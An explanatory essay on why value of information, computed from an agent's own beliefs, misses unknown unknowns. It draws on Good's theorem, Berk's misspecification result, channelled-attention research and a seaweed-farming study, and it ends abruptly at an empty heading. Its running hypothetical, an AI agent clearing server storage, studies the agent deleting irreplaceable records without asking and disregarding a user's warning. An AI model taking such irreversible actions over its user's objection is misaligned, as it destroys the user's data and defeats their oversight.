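# Why value of information computed from an agent's own beliefs misses unknown unknowns

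## How an agent puts a value on a question

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information (VOI) is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by choosing after an answer arrives instead of before. A doctor can use it to judge whether to run a test before starting treatment. A software agent that carries out tasks for a person must repeatedly choose between going ahead and stopping to ask. Developers of AI systems base the rule for making that choice, called a query rule, on VOI.

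The agent computes the VOI of a question from the same beliefs and goals that guide its other choices, so nobody has to list separately when it should ask. This computed value can differ from the question's true value, which is the average gain from asking under the real odds.

### Beliefs, evidence and expected utility

In decision theory, an agent is anything that holds beliefs and chooses actions, whether a person or a program. For example, an agent clearing storage on a company's server might find a folder of old records. It can delete the folder or keep it, and the right choice depends on whether another copy of the records exists.

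The agent expresses its beliefs as probabilities that add up to 1 across all the possibilities it considers. Its hypothesis space is the set of possibilities to which it gives some probability. Someone looking for lost keys may have a hypothesis space of three places: the coat, the desk and the car. The agent at the server has two hypotheses, that a copy exists elsewhere and that this folder holds the only copy.

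When evidence comes in, the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $e$ is the evidence. $P(h)$ is the agent's probability for the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, $P(h \mid e)$ is its probability after seeing it, and $P(e \mid h)$ is the probability it gives the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the agent initially believes that 20 in every 100 such folders hold the only copy. It then finds a log entry for a completed backup that does not name the folder. The agent would expect an entry like this for 72 of the 80 folders that have a copy elsewhere, and for 3 of the 20 that do not. That makes 75 folders with an entry, 3 of which hold the only copy, so the probability that the folder holds the only copy drops from 20% to 4%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*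 breaks the procedure into two main steps. The agent first assigns zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out. It then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to 1, which preserves their ratios.

To decide what to do, the agent needs utilities as well as probabilities, because a small chance of a disaster may outweigh a large chance of a minor benefit. Utilities are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. For the folder, suppose the utilities are as follows.

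| | Another copy exists | This is the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | +10 | −100 |
| Keep the folder | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. In the folder example, deletion has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 before the agent reads the log, so the agent does better to keep the folder. After the agent reads the log, the expected utility of deletion rises to 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.6, and deletion becomes the better choice.

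### Acting now or asking first

Now give the agent a further option: it can ask the user whether another copy exists. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ and available actions $a$, the value of information is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\max_{a} EU(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_{a} EU(a)$$

The second term is the expected utility of the best action now. For the first term, the agent works out what it would believe after each possible answer and which action would then be best. It then averages the expected utilities of those actions, weighting each by how likely it thinks the answer is. *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), gives essentially this formula.

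Given the log entry, the agent expects 5.6 points from deleting the folder at once. If it asks, and the user always answers correctly, there is a 96% chance that the user will say another copy exists, in which case the agent deletes the folder and gains 10 points, and a 4% chance that the user will say there isn't one, in which case it keeps the folder and gets 0. The average is 9.6, so the question is worth 9.6 − 5.6 = 4 points. The agent should ask if it loses 1 point for interrupting the user, but delete the folder without asking if it loses 5.

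An unreliable answer is worth less. If the user is right only nine times in ten, the agent should still keep the folder if the user says no other copy exists, and delete it if the user says one does. But it will sometimes make the wrong choice, so the value of the question falls from 4 to 2.64.

All of the value comes from the answers that would change the agent's action. In 96 cases out of 100, the fully reliable user confirms that a copy exists and the agent deletes the folder, as it would have done without asking. The question's value therefore comes from the other four cases. When no possible answer would change the choice, the VOI is zero. *Simple Decisions* gives the example of a doctor who will treat a patient whatever a test shows, so the result has no value for the decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision framework for AI assistants, adds that an answer may also matter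 because it authorises something. An answer cannot have positive value unless it changes beliefs, permissions or the worth of later actions. The framework's definition of VOI subtracts the cost of asking, whereas the formula above leaves that cost to be compared separately.

An agent can reach the same number through regret, the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded in the same circumstances. *Simple Decisions* assigns a utility of −1 to being caught in the rain without an umbrella and −0.1 to being in the rain with one, so leaving the umbrella at home on a wet day has a regret of 0.9. Deleting the only copy of the records has a regret of 100, because keeping the folder would have yielded 0 instead of −100. The agent gives that outcome a probability of 4%, so the expected regret of deleting the folder is 4, which equals the value of the question. Whenever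 an answer would settle the matter completely, its VOI equals the expected regret of acting now. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, values each fact that an agent could ask about at the regret that can arise if the fact stays unknown.

The formula applies to language models with little change. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, prompt a model to put probabilities on what the user might want. The model then simulates the user's possible replies to each candidate question and re-estimates the probabilities after each one. It asks the question with the highest VOI after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops once no question's VOI exceeds its penalty.

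Dong and colleagues compared this method with several others, including one where the agent asks questions until its stated confidence passes a fixed threshold. That threshold stays the same whatever the stakes. In one of their tests, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so the same degree of doubt justified more questions about the illness. With 0.01 points deducted per question, the VOI method reached a utility of 14.14 on this mixed task, against 11.49 for the best-tuned threshold. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of the 20 combinations of task and deduction they tried.

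Both the formula and this method consider one question at a time. As *Simple Decisions* points out, this is a shortcut, and it may miss the best sequence of questions. For example, half of a safe's combination is worth nothing alone, so an agent that values questions one at a time may never ask for either half.

### Good's theorem

The modern form of VOI dates from the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for practical sampling problems, such as whether a larger sample would be worth its cost. Ronald Howard's *Information value theory* (1966) used both the probabilities and the economic stakes of a decision to put a numerical value on removing or reducing any uncertainty.

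A year later the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers expected utility. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on much evidence to one based on little, if both are correct for the evidence they use. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

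The proof takes a few lines, here in the form that Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives it. For each action $a$ and answer $y$, let $g(a,y)$ be the part of the action's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the answer would be $y$:

$$g(a,y) = \sum_{s} P(s,y)\,U(a,s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the possible states of the world. An agent that acts now must pick one action for all the answers it might have heard, so the best it can expect is $\max_a \sum_y g(a,y)$. An agent that asks first can pick a different action for each answer, and can expect $\sum_y \max_a g(a,y)$. Whatever single action the first agent picks, its contribution under each answer is at most the largest contribution available under that answer. Adding up over the answers gives

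$$\sum_{y} \max_{a} g(a,y) \;\geq\; \max_{a} \sum_{y} g(a,y)$$

and the difference between the two sides is the VOI. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the answer turns out to be. For the folder, with a fully reliable user, deletion contributes 9.6 from the cases in which a copy exists and −4 from the cases in which none does, while keeping the folder contributes nothing in either. The agent that acts now has to take the −4 along with the 9.6. The agent that asks can take the 9.6 and avoid the −4.

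Neth stresses in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's claim is about what an agent can foresee. An unlucky agent can still get an answer that misleads them, but they cannot expect in advance to lose by learning it.

Both sides of the inequality behind the guarantee use the agent's own probabilities for the state of the world and for the answers it may hear. The proof does not require those probabilities to be accurate, so the agent's confidence that it will gain from an answer is only as reliable as they are. Neth also notes Good's 1974 result that the argument does not carry over to deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing.

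A second assumption is that the agent is certain it will update on the answer by Bayes' rule and then take the action that looks best. This belief about its own future conduct could be false. Skyrms makes explicit a further condition, that the inquiry must not change the thing it investigates. In an Abbott and Costello film, for example, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

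Neth shows that the theorem fails for an agent that is unsure it will update correctly. In one example, an agent that thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance it will overreact to a coin toss should decline to see the result, even for free. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das, 2023) and *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* (Ye) describe other failures, which arise when agents cannot always tell what evidence they have or do not maximise expected utility.

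### Possibilities the agent leaves out

The sums in the VOI formula run only over the agent's hypothesis space. If the truth lies outside that space, the agent's model is misspecified. For example, the person hunting for keys only in the coat, the desk and the car has a misspecified model if the keys are still in the front door.

Every model has such gaps, and many are harmless. The agent at the server loses nothing by having no hypothesis about the colour of the user's chair. An unknown unknown is a possibility that would change what the agent ought to do, but that the agent leaves out or treats as practically impossible. If a host asks guests about nuts and dairy but never considers that one of them might be allergic to sesame, that possibility is an unknown unknown.

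In the guessing tasks that Dong and colleagues used, the agent chose from a known list of 100 animals or 15 diseases, and the right answer was on the list. The scores therefore show how well the rule works when the hypothesis space contains the truth.

The agent at the server treats the danger of deleting the only copy as an ordinary uncertainty. It gives that possibility a probability of 4%, which is enough to make a question worth 4 points. The same danger would be an unknown unknown for an agent that took for granted that every folder on the server had a backup.

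## Why the value falls to zero where the agent is most wrong

An agent that calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs assigns little value to asking about something it considers almost impossible. This saves time when the agent is right, but when it is wrong, it skips the question because of the error that an answer would have corrected.

### The folder example with higher stakes

Suppose the records on the server matter more than before, so that deleting the only copy loses 1,000 points instead of 100. Deleting a folder that has a copy elsewhere still gains 10, keeping the folder yields 0, and interrupting the user costs 1. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that this folder is the only copy. Deleting it then has an expected utility of

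$$10(1-p) - 1000p = 10 - 1010p$$

This is positive when $p$ is below 10/1010, or about 0.0099. An agent that cannot ask will therefore delete the folder if it puts the probability of danger below about 1%, and keep it otherwise.

An agent that asks a fully reliable user will delete the folder if a copy exists and keep it if none does, so it expects 10(1 − *p*). Subtracting what it expects without asking gives

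$$\mathrm{VOI} = \begin{cases} 1000p & \text{if } p < 10/1010 \\ 10(1-p) & \text{if } p \geq 10/1010 \end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the agent would delete the folder anyway, so the answer helps only if the folder is the only copy, in which case it saves 1,000 points. Above the threshold, the agent would keep the folder anyway, so the answer helps only if the folder is safe to delete, and deleting it then gains 10 points. The value of the answer peaks at 9.9 points at the threshold, where the agent has no preference between deleting and keeping the folder.

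The agent loses 1 point by asking, so it asks when $p$ lies between 0.001 and 0.9. Above 0.9 it keeps the folder without asking, and at worst it misses a gain of 10 points. Below 0.001 it deletes the folder without asking, and it loses 1,000 points if that is a mistake.

Now suppose an agent puts the danger at one in 10,000. It computes the value of the question as 0.1, a tenth of the points it would lose by asking, so it goes ahead without asking. If 5% of such folders are the only copy, the true value of the question is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The agent has undervalued the question by a factor of 500, the same factor by which it underestimates the danger. It expects to gain about 9.9 points per folder but loses 40.5 on average.

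| Agent's probability of "only copy" | Choice without asking | Computed value | True value if 5% are only copies | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keep | 9.5 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 0.5% | Delete | 5 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.01% | Delete | 0.1 | 50 | No |
| 0.001% | Delete | 0.01 | 50 | No |

The agent at 0.5% is wrong by a factor of ten, but it still has enough doubt to ask, so its error does little damage. Once an agent is confident enough to delete the folder without asking, the true value of asking stays at 50 no matter how much more confident it becomes, while the value it computes keeps shrinking towards zero.

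The question is worth more to the overconfident agent than to one that knows the real odds, because the latter would have kept the folder anyway. Of the 50 points, 40.5 come from taking the danger seriously, which is enough to stop the agent from deleting. The other 9.5 come from finding out which folders are safe to delete. Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, divides the gain in a similar way for people who are unaware of some possible states of the world. He defines a value of awareness alongside VOI and shows that the two add up to a constant, so VOI is smaller when the value of awareness is larger.

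### Overconfidence in real forecasts

The factor of 500 comes from invented numbers, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, found a factor of similar size in real forecasts. They took 382 US Department of Energy forecasts of energy demand in 1990, each with a range. The true figures were known by then, so they could compare the value a forecaster would have computed for perfect information with the value it would actually have had.

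Hammitt and Shlyakhter measured the loss from a wrong forecast by its squared error, so the value of perfect information is the average squared error. The forecasters had not stated how likely the truth was to fall within their ranges, so Hammitt and Shlyakhter assumed a probability of 68%, which makes each end of a range one standard deviation from the forecast. Under that assumption, and with normally distributed errors, the computed value was 668 times too low.

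Most of the gap came from 67 forecasts that missed by more than ten standard deviations. Without them, the factor dropped to about 15. Information would have helped the forecasters most in the cases that their own ranges made practically impossible. A forecaster who gave a single figure with no range would have computed a value of zero for that information.

People often give ranges that are too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite studies in which people gave ranges meant to contain the truth 98% of the time, and the truth fell outside 20–45% of them. Weather forecasters do much better, probably because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn how each turned out.

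An agent can also overvalue a question. If half of the folders are actually the only copies and the agent thinks 5% are, it computes a value of 9.5 when the true value is 5. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give a different example of overvaluation and stress that no general rule links uncertainty to VOI. But they also note that in many risk analysis problems, the payoffs are roughly proportional to the uncertain quantity. In those problems, overconfidence makes the computed value too low.

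### A tiny probability and a probability of zero

Suppose a company rule requires the agent to check with the user before it deletes any old records, whatever value it assigns to asking. The user replies that no other copy exists. Will the agent keep the folder?

Suppose the agent had put the danger at 0.01% before the user warned that the backup was missing. If it regards the user as fully reliable, it raises its probability to 100% and keeps the folder. If it thinks the user is right 999 times in 1,000, Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 9%, well above the 1% or so at which it stops deleting, so it still keeps the folder. But if it thinks the user is right only 99 times in 100, the probability rises to 0.98%, just below the threshold, and it deletes the folder despite the warning, because it considers a mistake by the user about a hundred times as likely as a missing backup. The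 computed value of asking this user is exactly zero, since neither answer would change what the agent does.

A more reliable answer or a second opinion could still correct an agent that starts by giving the true hypothesis a tiny probability, but nothing the user says can correct an agent that starts by giving it zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability by another factor, so a hypothesis that starts at zero never gains probability through Bayesian updating, as Autzen (2018) notes in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*.

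The agent must then explain the reply some other way, perhaps by concluding that the user was thinking of a different folder or forgot about the nightly backup. If the user repeats the warning, the agent can only shift its belief towards whichever of these explanations fits best. If the agent has also ruled out any mistake by the user, it gave the reply a probability of zero. Applying Bayes' rule then means dividing zero by zero, which leaves the agent's updated beliefs undefined.

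Getting an agent to ask is therefore a different problem from getting it to act on the answer. The true value of a question depends on what the agent would do with the reply. The question is worth 50 points for the agent at 0.01% that trusts its user completely, but nothing for the agent at zero, because that agent deletes the folder whatever the user says. Forcing it to ask loses 1 point per folder and saves no records. To save them, the company would need something that acts on the answer regardless of the agent's beliefs, such as a lock that blocks the deletion whenever the user objects.

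A designer can unintentionally give a possibility zero probability by leaving it off a list or ending a range too soon. In one of Hammitt and Shlyakhter's examples, the better choice changes when an unknown quantity passes 1. Someone who is sure the quantity is below 1 will calculate that learning it has zero value, even if it could really be 3.

### Why more data can make it worse

Experience might seem bound to correct such errors in the end. It usually does if the agent's hypothesis space contains the truth. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens if it does not. Berk proved that under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the agent's beliefs close in on a limited set of hypotheses. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth, and the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

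$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the real probability of an observation and $Q(y)$ is its probability according to the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if the two match everywhere, and it becomes large if the hypothesis gives a low probability to something that happens often.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.5 or that it is 0.9. The divergence is 0.020 for the first hypothesis and 0.311 for the second. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 1.8, and each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 by 5. Ten tosses with six heads therefore multiply the odds in favour of 0.5 by 5⁴/1.8⁶, or about 18. An agent that starts with even odds and sees 30 heads in 50 tosses ends up more than two million to one in favour of a fair coin. In general, the odds between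 two hypotheses grow roughly like $e^{nd}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $d$ is the difference between the divergences, so even a small difference eventually makes the agent nearly certain.

The agent would have predicted the correct 60% chance of heads if it had stayed unsure, with a probability of 3/4 on 0.5 and 1/4 on 0.9. Updating on the tosses instead moves its prediction towards 0.5. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that Bayesian updating generally ends at the closest single hypothesis, even where a mixture of hypotheses is exactly right. They also show that an agent can reach the best mixture by moving only part of the way towards each Bayesian update, in steps that shrink at a suitable rate.

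Data can lead the agent at the server into the same error. Suppose it considers only two possible rates at which a folder is the only copy, one in 10,000 and one in two, and initially thinks them equally likely. The real rate is 5%. The agent goes through records of folders that staff have already checked, and finds that exactly 5% of them were the only copy.

| Folders in the records | Only copies among them | Probability that the next folder is an only copy | Computed value of asking | What the agent does |
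|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 7.5 | Asks |
| 20 | 1 | 0.48% | 4.8 | Asks |
| 40 | 2 | 0.015% | 0.15 | Deletes without asking |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01% | 0.1 | Deletes without asking |

The agent asks at first, but stops asking after 40 folders, two of which were only copies. A rate of one in 10,000 fits those two folders very badly, but a rate of one in two fits the other 38 even worse. After 100 folders, five of them only copies, the agent is almost certain that the rate is one in 10,000. An agent that considered every rate from 0 to 1 would have settled near 5% on the same evidence.

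If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent still tends to become certain of one of them, and chance decides which. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) considered a fair coin and an agent that allows only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. The agent is more than 99% sure of one of the two in about 73% of samples after 1,000 tosses, and in more than 99% of samples after a million. If the agent considers 0.42 and 0.6 instead, 0.42 is slightly closer to the truth, and the agent eventually becomes almost certain of it. But after 1,000 tosses, the agent is still more than 99% sure of 0.6 in about 15% of samples. Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees so often report near-certainty, sometimes for trees that contradict each other.

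Berk's result has limits, and Berk gave an example in which the agent's beliefs never settle down, even within the set of closest hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that beliefs gather near the closest hypotheses in much larger hypothesis spaces too, but again only under certain conditions. When such conditions fail, the outcome can be worse. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted simple regression models that assumed constant noise to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, Bayesian updating favoured worse and worse models.

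The theorem also applies to what *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls exogenous learning, in which the agent's actions don't affect the data it sees. An agent that decides when to ask does affect that data, which gives its errors another way to persist.

### When an answer does harm

By Good's theorem, an agent that trusts its own model never computes a negative value for free information, but the true value can be negative. Galanis's *The value of information under unawareness* shows that this can happen when an agent is unaware of some possibilities, even if its probabilities for everything it is aware of are correct. The agent misreads what it learns and makes a worse choice as a result.

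*Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners* (Kornemann, 2026) studies a person who already relies on several sources, misunderstands some of them, and then gains access to another that they understand perfectly. The main example is an investor with two assets, A and B. One existing source reports the return on A, and another reports the average return on the two. The investor believes the reported returns on A are higher than an investor like them can achieve, perhaps because of fees, but the reports are accurate.

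For instance, suppose A really returns 6.8% and B returns 4%, but the investor halves whatever the sources report for A. From the two existing sources, the investor infers 3.4% for A, which is too low, and 4% for B, which is right. The investor then receives a very precise report that the two returns sum to 10.8%. The investor's model cannot fit all three reports, and the best fit that matches the new one is 3.2% for A and 7.6% for B. The investor now has the right total but is further from the truth about both assets, and so divides the money worse than before.

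Kornemann proves that when there are two or more unknowns, any new source would be harmful under some misunderstanding of the existing sources. The harm has no upper limit, and some harm is possible however slight the misunderstanding. With a single unknown, a correctly understood source can never make matters worse in this model. Someone who knows exactly how the investor interprets the existing sources can also design a new one that is safe.

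Scientists face a related problem when they choose experiments by how much they expect to learn from each. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes how a wrong model can favour experiments that look highly informative but yield less information than expected. Callahan and Catanach, in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, show that the experiments ranked as most informative can amplify the model's bias and lead to confident but wrong conclusions.

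## Why a confident error can last

Berk's result describes an agent that takes in all the data and still settles on a wrong hypothesis. Most agents take in only some of the data, because reading files, running checks and asking people take time. They look at whatever could affect their choice according to their model. If the model is wrong, the evidence against it is likely to be in the data they skip.

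Suppose the server in the folder example produces a nightly report listing every folder that the backup missed. An agent that is certain every folder has a backup expects the report to be empty, so it never opens it. Reading the report once would show the agent its mistake, but without doing so it can go on for years deleting folders that have no backup.

### What the agent sees no reason to notice

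In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (2023), Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein ask when a person with a wrong model will eventually discover the error. They use the term channelled attention for paying attention only to what one's model implies is relevant. The paper has not yet appeared in a journal, and Gagnon-Bartsch's website lists it as under revision for the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Rabin's *Working Papers* page still dates it August 2023.

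The framework removes the other obstacles to learning. The person repeatedly faces similar decisions, sees how every option would have turned out, and can look up any past result. Anyone who paid attention to everything would discover the error, so it can last only because of inattention.

An attentional strategy is a plan for what to notice and how to act on it. It is sufficient if the person, judging by their own model, expects to do no worse with it than with any other. The person therefore computes a value of zero for everything they ignore. A sufficient strategy is minimal if the person would expect to do worse by ignoring anything more.

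To test whether an error can last, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues compare how well two models explain what the person has noticed:

$$\frac{P(n_t \mid \pi)}{P(n_t \mid \lambda)}$$

Here $n_t$ is everything the person has noticed by time $t$, $\pi$ is the person's model, and $\lambda$ is an alternative, usually the true model. If there is any chance that this ratio gets arbitrarily close to zero over time, the error is attentionally unstable, and the person will eventually drop the model. Otherwise the error is attentionally stable for that strategy.

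The test assumes that people can abandon a model when a rival is an overwhelmingly better explanation of what they have noticed. An agent that only updates by Bayes' rule cannot do this, so it would keep even the errors that the test counts as unstable.

### The cold medicine

In the paper's main example, a patient wants to know whether a cold medicine is worth its price. The patient is unsure how often they recover quickly with the medicine, but feels sure that they rarely recover quickly without it. They therefore track only the colds they treat.

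Suppose a quick recovery is worth 10 points, the medicine costs 3 points, and half of all colds clear up quickly with or without it. The patient is certain that only 10% of untreated colds clear up quickly. By tracking treated colds, the patient correctly learns that half of them do. The medicine then seems to raise the chance of a quick recovery by 40 percentage points, which is worth 4 points per cold, so the patient keeps buying it. In fact, the medicine does nothing, and the patient loses 3 points on every cold.

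The patient is right about treated colds, so everything they notice fits their model and the error lasts. Untreated colds would expose the error quickly, and the patient could learn about them from friends who don't take the medicine. Ten quick recoveries in 20 untreated colds would be about 27,000 times as likely if the true rate were 50% as if it were the 10% the patient believes.

The patient gives the true rate zero probability, and attention takes them almost no effort. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues note that if the patient gave the truth even a slight chance, they would eventually discover the error. The researchers use these two extremes to represent a more ordinary case, in which the truth seems very unlikely and looking takes a little effort. The agent that puts the danger at 0.01% is in that position. It is also worse off than the patient in one way, because a user who is never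 asked gives no answer for the agent to look up later, whereas the results of untreated colds exist whether or not the patient looks at them.

People can miss things in plain sight. In a 2013 experiment that Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans for cancerous nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, even though eye-tracking showed that they had looked straight at it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that giving an AI model a narrow task can similarly make it leave out safety-critical signals it would otherwise report.

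The framework leaves out the fact that some events are hard to ignore. A user who has just lost their records will probably complain, but an agent can attribute one complaint to user error. The rate of complaints over hundreds of deletions would be much harder to explain away, but an agent that is sure of its backups has no reason to calculate that rate.

### Seaweed farmers and pod size

In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) looked for this kind of failure among seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them about five weeks later. They had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average.

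Of the 489 farmers surveyed, 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess what size was best. But at most 2% were unable to answer the questions about the distance between lines or between pods.

The researchers then ran trials with 117 of these farmers, chosen at random, on the farmers' own plots. Sixty-five farmers cut their pods as usual, and field staff helped them sort the pods into small, medium and large before planting. The other 52 tried a wider range of sizes and two spacings.

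| Change in pod size | Median estimated gain in income |
|---|---|
| From the farmer's average to the best of the sizes already in use | 7% |
| From the worst to the best of the sizes already in use | 23% |
| From the farmer's average to the best of the wider range | 38% |

These gains are projected from the trial yields and assume that prices and the farmers' other methods stay the same. A spacing of 15 cm was better for 80% of the farmers who tested it, and the average farmer was already using about that. The farmers were therefore close to the best choice on spacing, which they tracked, but well short of it on what they didn't track.

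The first group's results also show that the farmers already had useful evidence. They cut pods of different sizes every season, so they were running a rough experiment on pod size, but they did not notice the results.

Taking part in the trials did not change this. The farmers helped with planting and weighing and saw all the raw results, but in the next survey their pod sizes had not changed significantly compared with those of a control group. Field staff then gave each farmer a simple table showing which size had earned the most on his plot, and talked it through with him. About two months later, the trial farmers' pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's (the average at the start was 106 grams).

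This last result is fairly weak. It was significant only at the 10% level, and not even then when the analysis allowed for fixed differences between farmers. Pods had shrunk in both groups since the first survey, but less among the trial farmers. There is stronger evidence that the tables had more effect than the trials alone, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.015 in the two versions of the analysis.

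Hanna and colleagues consider other explanations. The farmers responded to the tables, which they would have had no reason to do if cutting pods to an exact size were more trouble than it was worth. A typical farmer's pods varied by 39 grams, more than a third of the average weight, so the differences were probably not too small to see. Knowing that a summary was coming gave the farmers less reason to study the raw results, although they could have used what they learned in the meantime.

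In the theory behind the study, a farmer suspects pod size might matter but thinks this too unlikely to justify the effort of tracking size. The farmer then never sees the evidence that would raise the probability. Hanna and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large even if the effort is tiny. The farmers knew that pods came in different sizes but had no reason to think size was worth measuring.

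### Finding the error by accident

A person can still discover the truth by accident. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning: the person gathers evidence that seems useful under their wrong model, and the evidence turns out not to fit that model. Someone who believes in a miracle cure for baldness will eventually notice that they are still buying it, but someone who believes in a miracle cure for colds may never notice that it doesn't work, because colds go away anyway.

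Keeping a running total can reveal a confident error. An agent that is certain every folder has a backup expects to gain 1,000 points by deleting 100 folders. If five of those folders are the only copies, it ends up with −4,050 points. An agent that has to report its score will see that something is wrong.

An agent learns less from its total score about options it never takes. Suppose another agent is certain that every folder is an only copy. It keeps them all, expects a score of 0, and gets 0. It never finds out that it could have gained an average of 8.5 points per folder by asking. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues see the same pattern in Steven Levitt's 2016 study of a bagel seller who had trained as an economist. Levitt showed from the seller's own records that the seller stocked sensible quantities but consistently charged the wrong price. Sales at that price were as expected, so the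 seller had no reason to work out what a different price would have earned.

### Why doubt helps

Suppose the patient with the cold medicine is unsure whether 10% or 25% of untreated colds clear up quickly, when the true rate is 50%. The medicine seems worth buying at 10% but not at 25%, so the patient now has a reason to keep track of untreated colds. If 20 out of 40 clear up quickly, that result is about 315 times as likely at 50% as at 25%. Even if the patient never thinks of 50%, they will stop buying the medicine, because the records fit 25% far better than 10%.

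A larger error can therefore last longer than a smaller one. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give the example of a worker who has to submit receipts after business trips. A worker who is certain they never forget has no reason to check, but one who admits to forgetting occasionally might put the task on a to-do list, find it still there a year later, and realise they are more forgetful than they thought.

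Extra knowledge can make an error last longer for the same reason. In a 2022 experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, which the paper describes, people made repeated predictions with plenty of feedback. Many of them neglected base rates, giving too little weight to how common something is. Participants who were told some of the relevant probabilities at the start were less likely to correct this mistake than those who had to learn them from the results.

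This also helps explain why a newcomer may catch a mistake that an expert misses, even if the newcomer shares the expert's false belief. Suppose two agents are both certain that every folder has a backup. The one that has worked on the server for years knows that backups run every night. The new one thinks they might run weekly, which would affect how soon it can safely delete a folder, so it opens the backup log. It learns that backups do run every night, and also sees that some folders have never been backed up.

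### Why higher stakes may not expose the error

Raising the stakes can prompt an agent to ask a question, but only if the agent gives the danger some probability. Suppose an agent that puts the danger at 0.01% learns that deleting an only copy now loses 20,000 points instead of 1,000. The value it computes for the question rises from 0.1 points to 2, and it asks. An agent that gives the danger zero probability still computes a value of zero, because zero times any loss is zero.

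Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that for every wrong model in their framework, there is some decision in which the error leads to a loss and is stable. The loss can be arbitrarily large, because people decide what to ignore by its perceived value, regardless of its true value. The paper also cites experiments by Enke and colleagues (2023), in which very high stakes did not significantly reduce base-rate neglect and other common biases.

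Easier access to data doesn't necessarily help either. In the framework, giving a person a complete archive of past results doesn't correct a stable error, because the person still sees no reason to consult the relevant part. Handing the decision to an algorithm can even preserve an error that the person would otherwise have discovered. For example, many customers react more strongly to a price rise from $14.99 to $15.00 than to other one-cent rises. A ride-hailing firm unaware of this might notice it while studying demand to set its own prices. If the firm instead follows a pricing algorithm that also ignores the effect, it never has to look at the data.

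Incentives work better when they change what a person has to track. A patient who underestimates how often they forget their pills is more likely to discover the error if their doctor rewards them for keeping and reviewing a diary of the pills they take.

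## The case for keeping the rule and widening the beliefs

A defender of VOI can reply that these failures come from the agent's beliefs, not from the rule. The agent deletes the only copy of the records because it puts the danger at one in 10,000 when the real figure is one in 20. Applying the rule correctly to that wrong probability gives a bad decision, just as adding correctly gives the wrong total when a cashier types in the wrong price.

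An agent that knows the real odds values the question about the folder correctly, so it asks. When the agent's probabilities are accurate, no other rule for deciding whether to ask this question does better on average. If only one folder in 10,000 lacked a backup, an agent that always asks would lose 1 point per folder to save an average of 0.1. Better beliefs also help when there is nobody to ask, because an agent that takes the danger seriously keeps the folder.

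On this view, designers should keep the rule and widen the agent's beliefs, so that the agent gives some probability to more of the ways it could be wrong.

### What the rule achieves in practice

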